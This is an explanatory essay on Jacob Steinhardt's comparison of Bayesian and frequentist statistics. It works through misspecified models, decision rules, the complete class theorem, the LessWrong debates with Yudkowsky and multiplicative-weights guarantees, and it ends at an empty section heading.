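# Jacob Steinhardt's "Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists" and the problem of misspecified models

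## What the 2012 essay argues

"Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists" is an essay by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt about when to use each of the two main approaches to statistics. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over what might be true and revise it as data arrive. Frequentist methods don't use a starting distribution, and statisticians judge them by how often they would go wrong if used repeatedly. Steinhardt wrote the essay in October 2012, as a graduate student at Stanford, and posted it on a personal website and on LessWrong, a forum where Bayesian reasoning was popular. Steinhardt later completed a doctorate on robust learning under the computer scientist Percy Liang and then joined the statistics faculty at Berkeley.

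Steinhardt recommends Bayesian methods when you can get a good prior and good performance on average is enough. If you have no good prior, or you need a guarantee, he recommends frequentist methods.

### Priors, posteriors and wrong models

A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, or possible states of the world, that the analyst holds before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability that a given hypothesis assigns to the data. The analyst uses Bayes' theorem to get the posterior, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

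The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) gives the example of a student who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Either she is guessing and is right half the time, or she has some skill and is right three times in four. An observer who finds guessing twice as plausible gives these hypotheses prior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The student then identifies all five cups correctly. The likelihoods of this result are (1/2)⁵, about 0.03, if she is guessing and (3/4)⁵, about 0.24, if she has skill, so the posterior probability of skill rises to 243/307, or roughly 0.79.

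The calculation assumes that her true success rate is either one half or three quarters. If it is 0.9, both hypotheses are false. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses matches that process. Almost every model in use is probably misspecified. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) that there are very few situations where we should think a model is correctly specified.

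Suppose a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that its probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.7, and gives them equal prior probability. The coin then lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Each head favours 0.7 by a factor of 0.7/0.2, which is 3.5, and each tail favours 0.2 by a factor of 0.8/0.3, about 2.67. A head and a tail together therefore multiply the odds for 0.7 by 1.3125, and fifty such pairs multiply them by 1.3125⁵⁰, or about 800,000. The Bayesian ends up almost certain that the probability of heads is 0.7, although it is 0.5.

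More data would only make the Bayesian more confident. With 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds would be about 10⁵⁹ to 1 in favor of 0.7. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the general result. When the list of hypotheses is finite and all of them are false, the posterior still concentrates, under mild conditions, on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the true process would. For a fair coin, the divergence is about 0.09 per toss for 0.7 and 0.22 for 0.2, so the posterior concentrates on 0.7.

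A bad prior is easier to recover from than a misspecified model. If the fair coin is on the list with a prior probability of only one in a thousand, and the rest is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, then after the same 100 tosses the fair coin is about 12 times as probable as 0.7. Jewson draws this distinction for models with finitely many parameters, where the influence of the prior shrinks as the sample grows but more data generally does nothing to fix a misspecified model.

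A frequentist can use the same 100 tosses to build a confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality (1963). For n independent tosses with one fixed probability of heads p, the chance that the observed fraction of heads differs from p by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 0.05 with n = 100 gives ε = 0.136. The 95% interval is 0.5 ± 0.136, which contains the true value and excludes both of the Bayesian's hypotheses. At 99.9999% confidence, the margin roughly doubles to 0.269, and the interval includes 0.7.

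The 95% guarantee applies to the procedure for making intervals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses. Any particular interval either contains p or does not. If many people each tossed the coin 100 times and used this procedure, at least 95% of their intervals would contain p.

The recipe also relies on a model, and it fails when that model is wrong. For example, a faulty machine might toss the coin fairly once and then copy the first result 99 times. Each toss, taken alone, has a probability of one half of landing heads, but the observed fraction is always 0 or 1, so the interval always misses 0.5. If the probability drifts from toss to toss, there is no single p for the interval to contain, and the calculation gives no assurance about toss 101.

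Hoeffding's interval did better in the coin example because it allowed for every value of p between 0 and 1, while the Bayesian allowed for only two. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over all those values gets a 95% posterior interval of about 0.40 to 0.60, which also contains the true value and is narrower than Hoeffding's. The example therefore doesn't show that frequentist methods are better.

### Several debates at once

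Steinhardt addresses the essay to newcomers to machine learning and begins by complaining about the tone of the debate between Bayesians and frequentists. He says that opinions split by age and laboratory, that each side ridicules the other, and that the debate looks more like politics than scholarship.

Steinhardt attributes part of the trouble to people not separating several debates. He takes three from Andrew Critch, who had written about the subject on LessWrong: whether beliefs should take the form of probabilities, whether probabilities are beliefs or long-run frequencies, and whether a Bayesian or a frequentist algorithm is better for a particular problem. Steinhardt adds a fourth debate, about whether Bayesian or frequentist techniques are better suited to engineering an artificial intelligence.

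Choosing the right algorithm has practical consequences, and it is often much easier than settling the hard philosophical question of what probability means. Steinhardt worries that people choose a philosophy first and then pick algorithms to match it. He thinks a theory of knowledge is so far removed from a working statistical method that nobody should be surprised if a Bayesian philosophy leads to frequentist tools, or the other way round. So he leaves the interpretation of probability for a later essay and writes about algorithms.

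### What Steinhardt counts as frequentist

"Frequentist" covers a great many ideas, and Steinhardt picks out decision rules, guarantees and tools of analysis.

A frequentist decision problem has nearly the same ingredients as a Bayesian one. There is an unknown state of the world θ, a likelihood for the data X in each state, and a utility U(θ; a) for taking action a in state θ. The Bayesian also has a prior, and takes the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. The frequentist has no prior, and looks for the rule a(X), a plan for responding to any data that might turn up, which maximises

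min over θ of E[ U(θ; a(X)) | θ ].

The frequentist computes each rule's expected utility in every possible world, finds the world where the rule does worst, and chooses the rule whose worst-case expected utility is highest. This is harder than the Bayesian's problem, because a Bayesian can find the best action for just the data observed, while the frequentist has to choose the responses to all possible data sets together. Often nobody can solve the frequentist's problem exactly, so researchers settle for a method whose worst case they can prove is reasonably close to the best achievable.

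The rule still uses the likelihood. It protects against the worst θ inside the model, so dropping the prior does not help if the model does not include the true θ. A frequentist who allowed only 0.2 and 0.7 for the coin would have no protection if the coin were fair.

Guarantees are promises about an algorithm's output. With high probability over the way the data arose, the output will have some stated property, as with a confidence interval. Steinhardt is struck by how cheap extra confidence is. He writes that the size of an interval typically grows only logarithmically with the confidence one asks for, and that people should probably ask for 99.9999% whenever they can. (Hoeffding's margin grows even more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm. Keeping it at 0.136 while moving from 95% to 99.9999% takes about 390 tosses in place of 100.)

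Steinhardt finds another kind of guarantee even more remarkable. An algorithm can take samples from two distributions and, with high probability, output 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they differ by at least some chosen amount. For smaller differences, it may output anything. Except in those cases, the output depends almost entirely on the distributions, even though the samples are random.

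Tools of analysis are the mathematics for understanding random quantities. Steinhardt's examples include a family of bounds that contains Hoeffding's inequality. He sees no conflict between these tools and Bayesian methods, because a Bayesian can use them to study how a Bayesian model behaves.

### The guessing problem

Steinhardt uses a small puzzle to show how the decision rules differ. The world is in one of N states, and the player has no data. The player can take a safe action, which scores 0, or name one of the states. The player loses 1 point for naming the true state and gains 1 point for naming any other.

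Let N be 10. Whichever state the player names, there is a possible world in which the score is −1. The safe action never scores below 0, so the worst-case rule selects it. A Bayesian with a uniform prior names any state, say 7, and expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The frequentist, who follows the worst-case rule, looks foolishly timid for giving up a bet with a nine in ten chance of winning.

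Steinhardt says that he ignores strategies that involve chance to keep the illustration simple. If the player names a number drawn at random from 1 to 10, it matches the true state one time in ten, whatever that state is, so the expected score is 0.8 in every world. No strategy can guarantee a higher expected score, because none averages more than 0.8 across the ten worlds. When random strategies are allowed, the best worst-case expected score therefore equals the score the Bayesian expects.

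| Strategy | Expected score under a uniform prior | Expected score in the worst world |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Always name 7 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Name a state at random | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The gap in the essay's example therefore comes from the ban on randomising. Caring about the worst case does not by itself make a player timid. Even with randomising allowed, the two criteria rank strategies differently. A Bayesian with a uniform prior has no reason to prefer the random draw to always naming 7, since both average 0.8, while someone who worries about the worst world has a strong reason to prefer it.

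The difference grows when the prior is confident. Suppose the Bayesian believes that state 3 has a probability of only 0.01. Naming 3 then has an expected score of 0.98, compared with the random player's 0.8. If the prior is right, the random player gives up 0.18 points per round without any benefit. But if the world is in state 3, the Bayesian loses a point every round while the random player still averages 0.8. This illustrates Steinhardt's contrast better than the example he chose, because who does well depends on the quality of the prior.

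His contrast is also narrower than the words "Bayesian" and "frequentist" suggest. The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) with readers, counts any evaluation of a method under an assumed distribution for the data as frequentist. This includes worst-case analysis, which Gelman does not find useful, but also evaluations that average over a range of plausible parameter values, which need not match the prior used in the original inference.

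### For and against Bayes

Steinhardt acknowledges the case for Bayesian methods, citing Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem, which tie rational decisions to some underlying prior. He adds that these theorems ignore computation, so the best possible procedure may be Bayesian even though the best one a computer can run in reasonable time is not.

His more practical argument is that Bayes offers a general way to build algorithms. The analyst writes down how the data might have arisen, puts any expert knowledge into the prior, and then has a definite calculation to carry out. For complicated, structured problems such as modelling language, other approaches tend to be ad hoc, and the good ones often resemble Bayesian methods. Kneser–Ney smoothing, for example, began as an ad hoc technique for estimating the probabilities of rare word sequences. Researchers later found it very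 similar to approximate inference in an elaborate Bayesian model, the hierarchical Pitman–Yor process. Steinhardt also counts this example against Bayes, since it was probably much easier to invent the smoothing method than to find the Bayesian model it resembles.

Steinhardt's first objection is that a Bayesian method is only as good as its prior. In simple models the prior makes little difference, but frequentist methods would also do very well. In complex models the prior can matter a lot, and designing good priors was an unsolved problem. He cites his 2011 work with Zoubin Ghahramani, in which the most obvious ways of building a layered Bayesian model led to severe pathologies.

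More recent theory supports Steinhardt here. According to *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025), the guarantee that Bayesian inferences perform well over repeated use depends on the prior being correct. If the prior is wrong, the guarantee can fail, and some false hypotheses will frequently receive high posterior probability.

Another difficulty is that computing the posterior may take impractically long, even with a good prior. For example, learning the structure of a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Steinhardt contrasts this with a frequentist method for estimating 1,000 unknown quantities when only 10 of them differ from zero. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible choices of those 10, too many to try one by one. The method, L1-regularised least squares, avoids this search by penalising the total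 size of the estimates. Under suitable conditions, it provably finds the right 10 with high probability. This guarantee applies to the algorithm people actually run, whereas an approximation to a Bayesian posterior may have no such guarantee.

The last objection concerns adversaries and biased data. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can run the Bayesian's own model will win every round, and Steinhardt recommends a frequentist method, multiplicative weights, against such opponents. He also mentions that data may be heavily skewed because they were produced in a complicated way, for instance as the output of an optimisation procedure. This is the closest he comes to the problem of the coin, because a likelihood is supposed to describe how the data are produced. He does not develop the point about biased data, and works through only the example of the opponent.

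### Which method to use

Steinhardt concludes that Bayesian methods are the right choice when there is a good prior and average-case performance is enough, and frequentist methods when there is no way to get a good prior or when someone needs guaranteed performance. His example is a software package for wide distribution. Its developers cannot know what every user will do with it, but they can state a few assumptions that are easy to check and promise that the software works whenever they hold. The usefulness of that promise depends on how well users can check the assumptions, and it is harder to establish that 100 tosses were independent than to count them.

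He also likes building a Bayesian model and then testing it with frequentist checks, a compromise he credits to Gelman and the statistician Michael Jordan. The coin example shows why this helps. The posterior did not reveal the problem because it only compared the two hypotheses with each other. A check calculates how often the favoured hypothesis would produce data like these, and a coin with a heads-probability of 0.7 gives 50 heads or fewer in 100 tosses about once in 45,000 attempts. An analyst who saw that figure would reject the model despite the odds of 800,000 to 1 in its favour.

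Gelman still takes this view. In *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations*, he follows the statistician Don Rubin in treating Bayes as a framework for producing inferences and frequentism as a framework for evaluating them, so the two can work together. But the evaluation also needs assumptions. Someone has to choose which properties to test and what distribution of data to test them against, and Gelman thinks several standard checks rest on assumptions that almost never hold in real life.

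Even with the compromise, Steinhardt concludes that researchers should be "far from satisfied with either approach". Bayesian methods may make stronger assumptions than anyone can justify. Frequentist methods give little help in building models and require worst-case guarantees that are probably unattainable in general. He calls for a new statistical framework that can handle unknown priors, adversaries and limited computing power.

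Misspecified models are not on that list, and the word "misspecification" does not appear in the essay. Steinhardt writes about priors, assumptions and adversaries. A wrong likelihood would fall under "assumptions", but he does not single it out, and he takes the likelihood as given in the decision theory he contrasts with the Bayesian approach.

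## The Bayesian reply: an ideal that other methods approximate

Steinhardt's 2012 essay compared Bayesian and frequentist methods as practical tools. Some LessWrong readers instead saw Bayes as the standard for judging every method. One commenter argued that Bayesian and frequentist statistics are both useful only to the extent that they approximate what an ideal Bayesian would believe. Statisticians seldom know their true prior or likelihood, so a textbook Bayesian calculation is itself an approximation, and a frequentist method may come closer to the ideal answer.

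Steinhardt replied that he agreed with the comment and liked its framing. He did not intend to take a position on Bayesian epistemology, the view that ideal beliefs are probabilities revised by Bayes' theorem. If he had to take one, he would call Bayes "more correct" and use frequentist ideas to patch some of its holes.

By 2014 Steinhardt was arguing openly against Bayesian methods in his essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. In the comments he explained that he had once thought everything should have a Bayesian explanation, but that accumulated evidence had slowly changed his mind. He said Bayes had solved many problems, but so had other approaches, and he didn't think usefulness made any of them a universal norm.

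### Law and toolbox

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had made Bayesian reasoning popular on LessWrong, replied to Steinhardt there. He saw Bayes as a background theory of correct reasoning, so when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He was happy to use L1-regularised least squares on a problem with few non-zero unknowns, and saw it as a quick way to find answers that a Bayesian would rate highly. He would give up the theory only if it returned wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

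Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). On this view, exact Bayesian updating limits what any method can extract from the evidence, just as the Carnot engine, an idealised design that nobody can build, limits the efficiency of any heat engine. Similarly, every maze with an exit has a shortest path, whether or not anyone inside can find it. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left wall, but knowing that a shorter path exists may prompt someone to build a mapping app.

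Readers of Gelman's *Bayesian inference is not what you think it is!* (2025) argued over an example that tests the claim about explanations. One reader reduced it to a huge collection of coins, each with its own bias. Someone tosses a small random sample of the coins once each to estimate the average probability of heads across the collection. Suppose there are a million coins, and tossing 1,000 of them gives 900 heads. A frequentist estimates 0.9, with a 95% margin of about 0.043 from Hoeffding's inequality. A Bayesian who gives every coin an independent uniform prior moves from 0.5 to about 0.5001, because under that prior the tosses carry no information about the other 999,000 coins.

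The fault is in the prior, because independent priors on a million coins amount to near-certainty that the average is close to 0.5. A Bayesian who treats the coins as draws from one unknown distribution gets an answer near 0.9, so the frequentist estimate has a Bayesian explanation. But the independent prior looks like a modest statement of ignorance, and the frequentist answer makes the problem easy to notice. Another reader objected that in some cases Bayesians would use such a model only to copy a frequentist result.

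### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

Yudkowsky's confidence rested on a group of theorems. One of these, the Dutch book argument, shows that anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money, provided they will take either side of any bet at their stated odds. Suppose a gambler will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The pair costs her $1.10, and she gets back exactly a dollar whether or not it rains.

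Steinhardt was not persuaded by the argument, which he compared to telling a trader whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars to first make sure that no subset of its trades loses money. He would rather spend the effort on matching reality than on being consistent. Yudkowsky replied that a principle that inherently produces Dutch books must be giving some wrong answers, no matter how good the prior knowledge and the computer are.

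Yudkowsky is right about that, but coherence is a weak requirement. A Bayesian who allows a coin only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.7, is coherent, because the odds all come from one probability distribution and so no set of bets guarantees a loss. Yet after 50 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, this Bayesian will pay almost 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss is heads, and so will lose nearly 20 cents a toss on average.

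Cox's theorem derives probability without referring to betting. It represents degrees of plausibility as real numbers. It assumes that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and that of B given A, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. With some further conditions, any such scale can be converted to probability, as log odds can. Steinhardt's 2012 essay originally confused this theorem with the Dutch book argument, and he corrected the mistake after a commenter pointed it out.

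The further conditions are needed to rule out alternatives to probability. For example, the plausibility of "A and B" could be the lower of the two numbers it depends on, so that if both are 0.5, the plausibility of "A and B" is also 0.5. No rescaling turns this rule into probability, because the product of two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is always smaller than either. A commenter on the 2014 essay cited published counterexamples by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A later LessWrong post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, argues that Cox's original theorem does not even cover a fair six-sided die, and that the versions that work in real cases usually need unusual assumptions.

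### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, compares decision rules by their risk, the expected loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. Duanmu and Roy (2016) give the simplest version of the theorem in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*. If there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. Conversely, a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives every state positive probability.

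Steinhardt's guessing game with ten states is an example. The safe action, which scores 0, is not optimal under any prior. Under every prior, at least one state has a probability of at most 1/10, and naming that state has an expected score of at least 0.8. The theorem therefore implies that some rule dominates the safe action, and naming a state at random does. If the player cannot randomise, nothing dominates the safe action and the theorem no longer applies.

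Steinhardt stated the theorem without conditions in 2012, but it needs them. Duanmu and Roy note that when the unknown can be any real number, admissible rules need not be Bayes rules. For example, no rule dominates the sample mean as an estimate of the centre of a bell curve under squared error, but the sample mean is not the Bayes rule for any genuine prior. It is only the limit of Bayes rules for ever wider priors. The statistician Charles Stein showed that such a limit can also be inadmissible, as the sample mean is when three or more centres are estimated at once.

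The theorem holds again under compactness and continuity conditions. The version in *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) requires a convex loss function and a compact set of decisions, though the statistician Lucien Le Cam had weakened such requirements. Duanmu and Roy avoid regularity conditions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities, but their result covers a slightly larger class of rules than the admissible ones.

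One commenter in 2012 asked how frequentist methods could differ from Bayesian ones if a Bayesian rule always does at least as well, even in the worst case. They can differ because, by the theorem, some prior gives such a rule, but it need not be a prior that anyone believes. The rule with the best worst-case performance is often the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior, which is the prior under which the best rule's expected performance is worst.

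Suppose someone will see 100 tosses of a coin and must estimate its probability of heads, p, under squared-error loss. The rule with the lowest worst-case risk is (h + 5)/110, where h is the number of heads. A Bayesian would give the same answer if their prior were equivalent to ten imaginary tosses, five of them heads. The rule's risk is about 0.0021 for every p. The plain fraction h/100 has a risk of 0.0025 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0009 when p is 0.9. The risk of (h + 5)/110 is lower only if p is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

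With 10,000 tosses, the least favourable prior is equivalent to 100 imaginary tosses instead of ten. This prior is hard to interpret as a belief, because a plan to toss a coin more often shouldn't make anyone surer that it is nearly fair. Frequentists arrive at it by protecting against the worst case. A Bayesian who thinks the coin is heavily biased would use a different prior and get a different estimate.

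### Local optima

Steinhardt objected in 2014 that the theorem shows every local optimum is Bayesian but doesn't show which local optima are good. He would rather have a rule that is close to the best but can be improved slightly than one that performs terribly but can't be improved in every respect. He also thought frequentists gave better advice on choosing a rule, for instance by minimising the worst case.

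The coin example supports his point. Nothing dominates the rule that ignores the tosses and always answers 0.9, because only this rule has zero risk when p is exactly 0.9. It is the Bayes rule for someone certain that p is 0.9. If the coin is fair, however, its risk is 0.16, or 64 times that of the plain fraction of heads. A rule that discards the last toss and reports the fraction of heads in the first 99 is inadmissible, because the full fraction dominates it, but its risk is only about 1% higher than the full fraction's. Admissibility therefore favours the bad rule over the good one. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) calls the criterion "admittedly weak".

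Yudkowsky said that this was the theorem he understood least. He still thought it counted against non-Bayesian rules, and he wanted evidence that the Bayesian advantage was unfair, like that of a plan to buy the winning lottery ticket. Domination is fair in this sense because the better rule must do at least as well in every world, so anyone who throws away the hundredth toss should stop. But a rule can be admissible only because it happens to do well in a single world. The rule that always answers 0.9 is one example.

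He could also say that a person certain of 0.9 without evidence doesn't have well-calibrated prior knowledge. That is true, but success then depends mostly on the prior knowledge, which the theorem doesn't help anyone get. Yudkowsky said his strongest reason for being a Bayesian was a different result, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by which anyone with consistent preferences over gambles acts as if maximising expected utility. Steinhardt had essentially the same complaint about that theorem, since a person can have consistent preferences and still hold very inaccurate beliefs.

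### Repairing a wrong model

The complete class theorem compares rules only across the states in the model. If the true state is outside the model, a dominated rule may do better than the rule that dominates it. An ideal Bayesian avoids this problem by starting with a prior that includes every possibility, but real Bayesians can't do this and have to repair their models instead.

The most direct repair is a prior over models. Suppose the Bayesian with two hypotheses, 0.2 and 0.7, gives a prior probability of one in a thousand to a wider model in which p can take any value between 0 and 1. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the wider model is about 1.5 times as probable as 0.7. After 500 heads in 1,000, the odds in its favour exceed 10³³ to 1. A small prior probability on the wider model is enough, provided that model contains the truth.

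It doesn't if the probability drifts, or if the machine copies earlier results. The Bayesian can add models for these cases too, then a prior over kinds of models, and so on. A commenter in 2012 pointed out that this has to stop at some finite level, with no guarantee that the top level is close to right or that anyone can compute the answer. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, consider ending the regress with a hypothesis of "none of the above". To update on it, the analyst needs to know how probable the data would be if none of the listed models were true. Nobody has a good way to work that out, and the value the analyst chooses can change the results substantially.

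They instead recommend the kind of model checking that Steinhardt favoured, comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In a study of American elections, Gelman and colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. After letting the effect vary, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model also failed when they applied it to the 2008 election, and they expanded it again, without ever calculating the probability that a model was true.

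Gelman and Shalizi call this checking non-Bayesian because it can reject a model without any alternative to compare it with. A commenter on the 2012 essay thought an ideal Bayesian could still approve of it, because a model that fits badly would probably have a low posterior probability if anyone could calculate it. A check can find only the kinds of misfit the analyst tests for. If a coin gives 50 heads followed by 50 tails, counting the heads reveals no problem with the assumption that the coin is fair. The problem shows up in the number of switches between heads and tails, which is 1, when a fair coin would average 49.5.

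Another repair is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the Bayesian's odds of 800,000 to 1 for 0.7 over 0.2 shrink to about 4 to 1. But 1,000 tosses with 500 heads bring them back to 800,000 to 1. The method delays overconfidence but doesn't add the missing hypothesis, so Jewson's 2026 point that more data generally won't fix a misspecified model still applies.

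Misspecification can also make intervals too narrow even when the estimate is sound. Suppose a faulty recorder writes down each toss of a fair coin twice, so that 100 entries contain only 50 real tosses. If a Bayesian with a uniform prior treats the entries as independent, their 95% intervals will contain 0.5 only about 80% of the time. Hoeffding's interval is wider but also falls just short, containing 0.5 about 94% of the time. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* holds that frequentist intervals keep the right coverage in misspecified models while Bayesian ones lose it. This is true of frequentist intervals built to allow for the misspecification. Building one here would require suspecting that the recorder is faulty, and a Bayesian who suspected the same could include the fault in their model.

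Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on LessWrong in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. The agent values an action by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. For example, a hypothesis could say only that each toss of a coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, which may change from toss to toss in any way. An agent with this hypothesis would buy a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for less than 40 cents, sell one for more than 60 cents, and decline to trade at prices in between. The Dutch book argument does not allow for that gap, because it assumes a single price at which a person will both buy and sell.

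The drifting coin now fits the hypothesis, without anyone having to describe how it drifts. A coin with a probability of 0.7 still doesn't fit. Widening the set raises a problem that a commenter pointed out in worst-case rules in 2012. If the set includes a world where every action ends in disaster, the worst case is the same whatever the agent does, and the rule gives no guidance. Infra-Bayesian agents can put a prior over several such sets, so that one hopeless hypothesis doesn't make all actions score the same, but someone has to choose that prior.

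As of 2025, Gelman accepts that his models are false and uses Bayesian inference within them. He does not recall accepting a hypothesis as true in any of his hundreds of applied projects, and he wouldn't discard a model merely because it was false. His approach is very different from that of the ideal reasoner, whose prior contains the truth.

### Later arguments on LessWrong

The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) argued in *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* that the ideal does not fit how people hold knowledge. Bayesian theory assumes a complete list of hypotheses and of the logical relations between them, but people notice these relations piecemeal. Someone might give 98% probability both to the United States existing in 2100 and to California being a US state then, before noticing that the second implies the first.

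A reader proposed treating the implication as new evidence. Starting from independent beliefs and ruling out the impossible combination gives 99.96% for the United States and 97.96% for California. nostalgebraist tried longer chains of implications. With ten statements that each start at 70%, the same procedure raises the probability of the last one to 99.988%, although nobody has learned anything about the world. The reader answered that any method would go wrong if it treated selectively chosen evidence as impartial. That may be true, but it doesn't provide a better prior.

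*Against strong bayesianism* (2020) compares the ideal Bayesian with Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up the best action for every situation in a giant table. Blockhead gets the right answers without doing anything like thinking. An ideal Bayesian would have to simulate every logically possible universe, which the post also regards as different from thinking. Studying the ideal Bayesian may therefore teach little about how to think well. One commenter defended the ideal as a source of useful rules of thumb. Another cited Steinhardt's 2012 discussion of Kneser–Ney smoothing and asked whether philosophical Bayesianism mattered if the choice between Bayesian and frequentist tools made no practical difference.

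In the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* (2023), the frequentist participant credits Steinhardt with the argument that bandit algorithms, which learn from the rewards of their own choices, are a frequentist achievement. The participants end with a joint statement much like Steinhardt's 2012 call for a new framework. They agree that frequentism can describe algorithms people can run, that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited, and that a better theory would describe real algorithms and guide their design. They still disagree about whether Bayes would be the best approach with unlimited computation, because one of them thinks some beliefs cannot be expressed as probabilities.

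## What a guarantee can promise when the model is wrong

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt disputes the belief that frequentist methods work only if the model is correct or the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Hoeffding's interval does need such an assumption, and it fails for a coin whose probability of heads drifts. Steinhardt's answer is online learning, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions made one at a time and assumes nothing about how the data arise.

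Steinhardt's example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses. Before each race, several advisers each recommend a bet. The bettor chooses one to follow and afterwards sees how every adviser's bet turned out. Nobody can guarantee the bettor a profit, because all the advisers may be bad. But an algorithm can keep the bettor's regret small, where regret is the bettor's average loss per race minus that of the adviser who did best over all the races.

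### Multiplicative weights

Suppose there are N advisers and T races, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. The multiplicative weights algorithm, which textbooks often call Hedge, works as follows:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Before each race, pick an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow their advice.
3. After the race, multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed learning rate.

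With η = √(8 ln N / T), the bettor's expected average regret is at most √(ln N / (2T)). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. Each race multiplies it by at most exp(−η × the bettor's expected loss + η²/8), by the same lemma that lies behind Hoeffding's inequality. If the bettor's expected losses add up to L, the final total is at most N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best adviser, exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is that adviser's total loss. Comparing the two gives

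L − L\* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal, and dividing by T gives the bound. The argument does not depend on where the losses come from. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that the guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses, and that no algorithm can improve on its rate in the worst case.

With a billion advisers, the bound is about 0.10 after 1,000 races and 0.03 after 10,000. It grows very slowly with the number of advisers. With a thousand advisers, it would be 0.06 after 1,000 races, so having a million times as many less than doubles the bound.

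The guarantee for multiplicative weights can help someone whose model is wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 450 times in 1,000 tosses, with heads and tails well mixed, and a player has to call each toss. The player considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.55. The second is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a Bayesian's posterior concentrates on it, and the Bayesian calls heads and is wrong about 55% of the time. The hypothesis of 0.2 describes the coin badly but leads to the better call, tails. A player who uses multiplicative weights and scores each hypothesis by its wrong calls will be wrong at most 47% of the time on average. A Bayesian who allowed every probability between 0 and 1 would also learn to call tails, so the advantage appears only when the list of hypotheses is bad.

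Steinhardt points out that Bayesian updating is a version of the algorithm in which an adviser's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With η = 1, the multiplier e^(−loss) is then the likelihood. The Bayesian who allowed a fair coin only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.7 therefore has a guarantee too. Over any run of tosses, their total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most ln 2. They still lose money betting on heads, because even the better hypothesis, 0.7, is wrong.

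### When every adviser is bad

The same limit applies to the horse races. If the best of the billion advisers loses 0.9 per race, the guarantee after 10,000 races is an average loss of at most 0.93. Steinhardt states this limit explicitly. He assumes that "at least one model has error at most E" and guarantees an error of at most E + ε. He thinks this assumption compares well with the Bayesian assumption that the data were generated from the prior, which he says very rarely holds.

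A commenter on the 2014 essay pointed out that including every conceivable adviser doesn't solve the bettor's problem. For yes-or-no predictions over T rounds, there are 2^T possible sequences of answers. With an adviser for each sequence, one of them is sure to be perfect, but ln N is now T ln 2, so the bound stays at 0.59 however long the run, which is worse than the expected loss of 0.5 from tossing a coin. Steinhardt agreed that progress requires assumptions about structure. The bound appealed to him because it holds when the data are correlated or even chosen by an adversary, and when the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

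He also showed how to include a very large set of advisers without treating them equally. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method whose prior covers every computer program. In Steinhardt's frequentist version, roughly k/ε² rounds suffice to come within ε of the best program of at most k bits. A program of 1,000 bits and an ε of 0.01 would require about ten million rounds. The penalty on longer programs plays much the same role as a prior, but a badly chosen penalty only delays the guarantee for some programs. Nobody could run the method, because it involves every possible program.

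### Rock-paper-scissors

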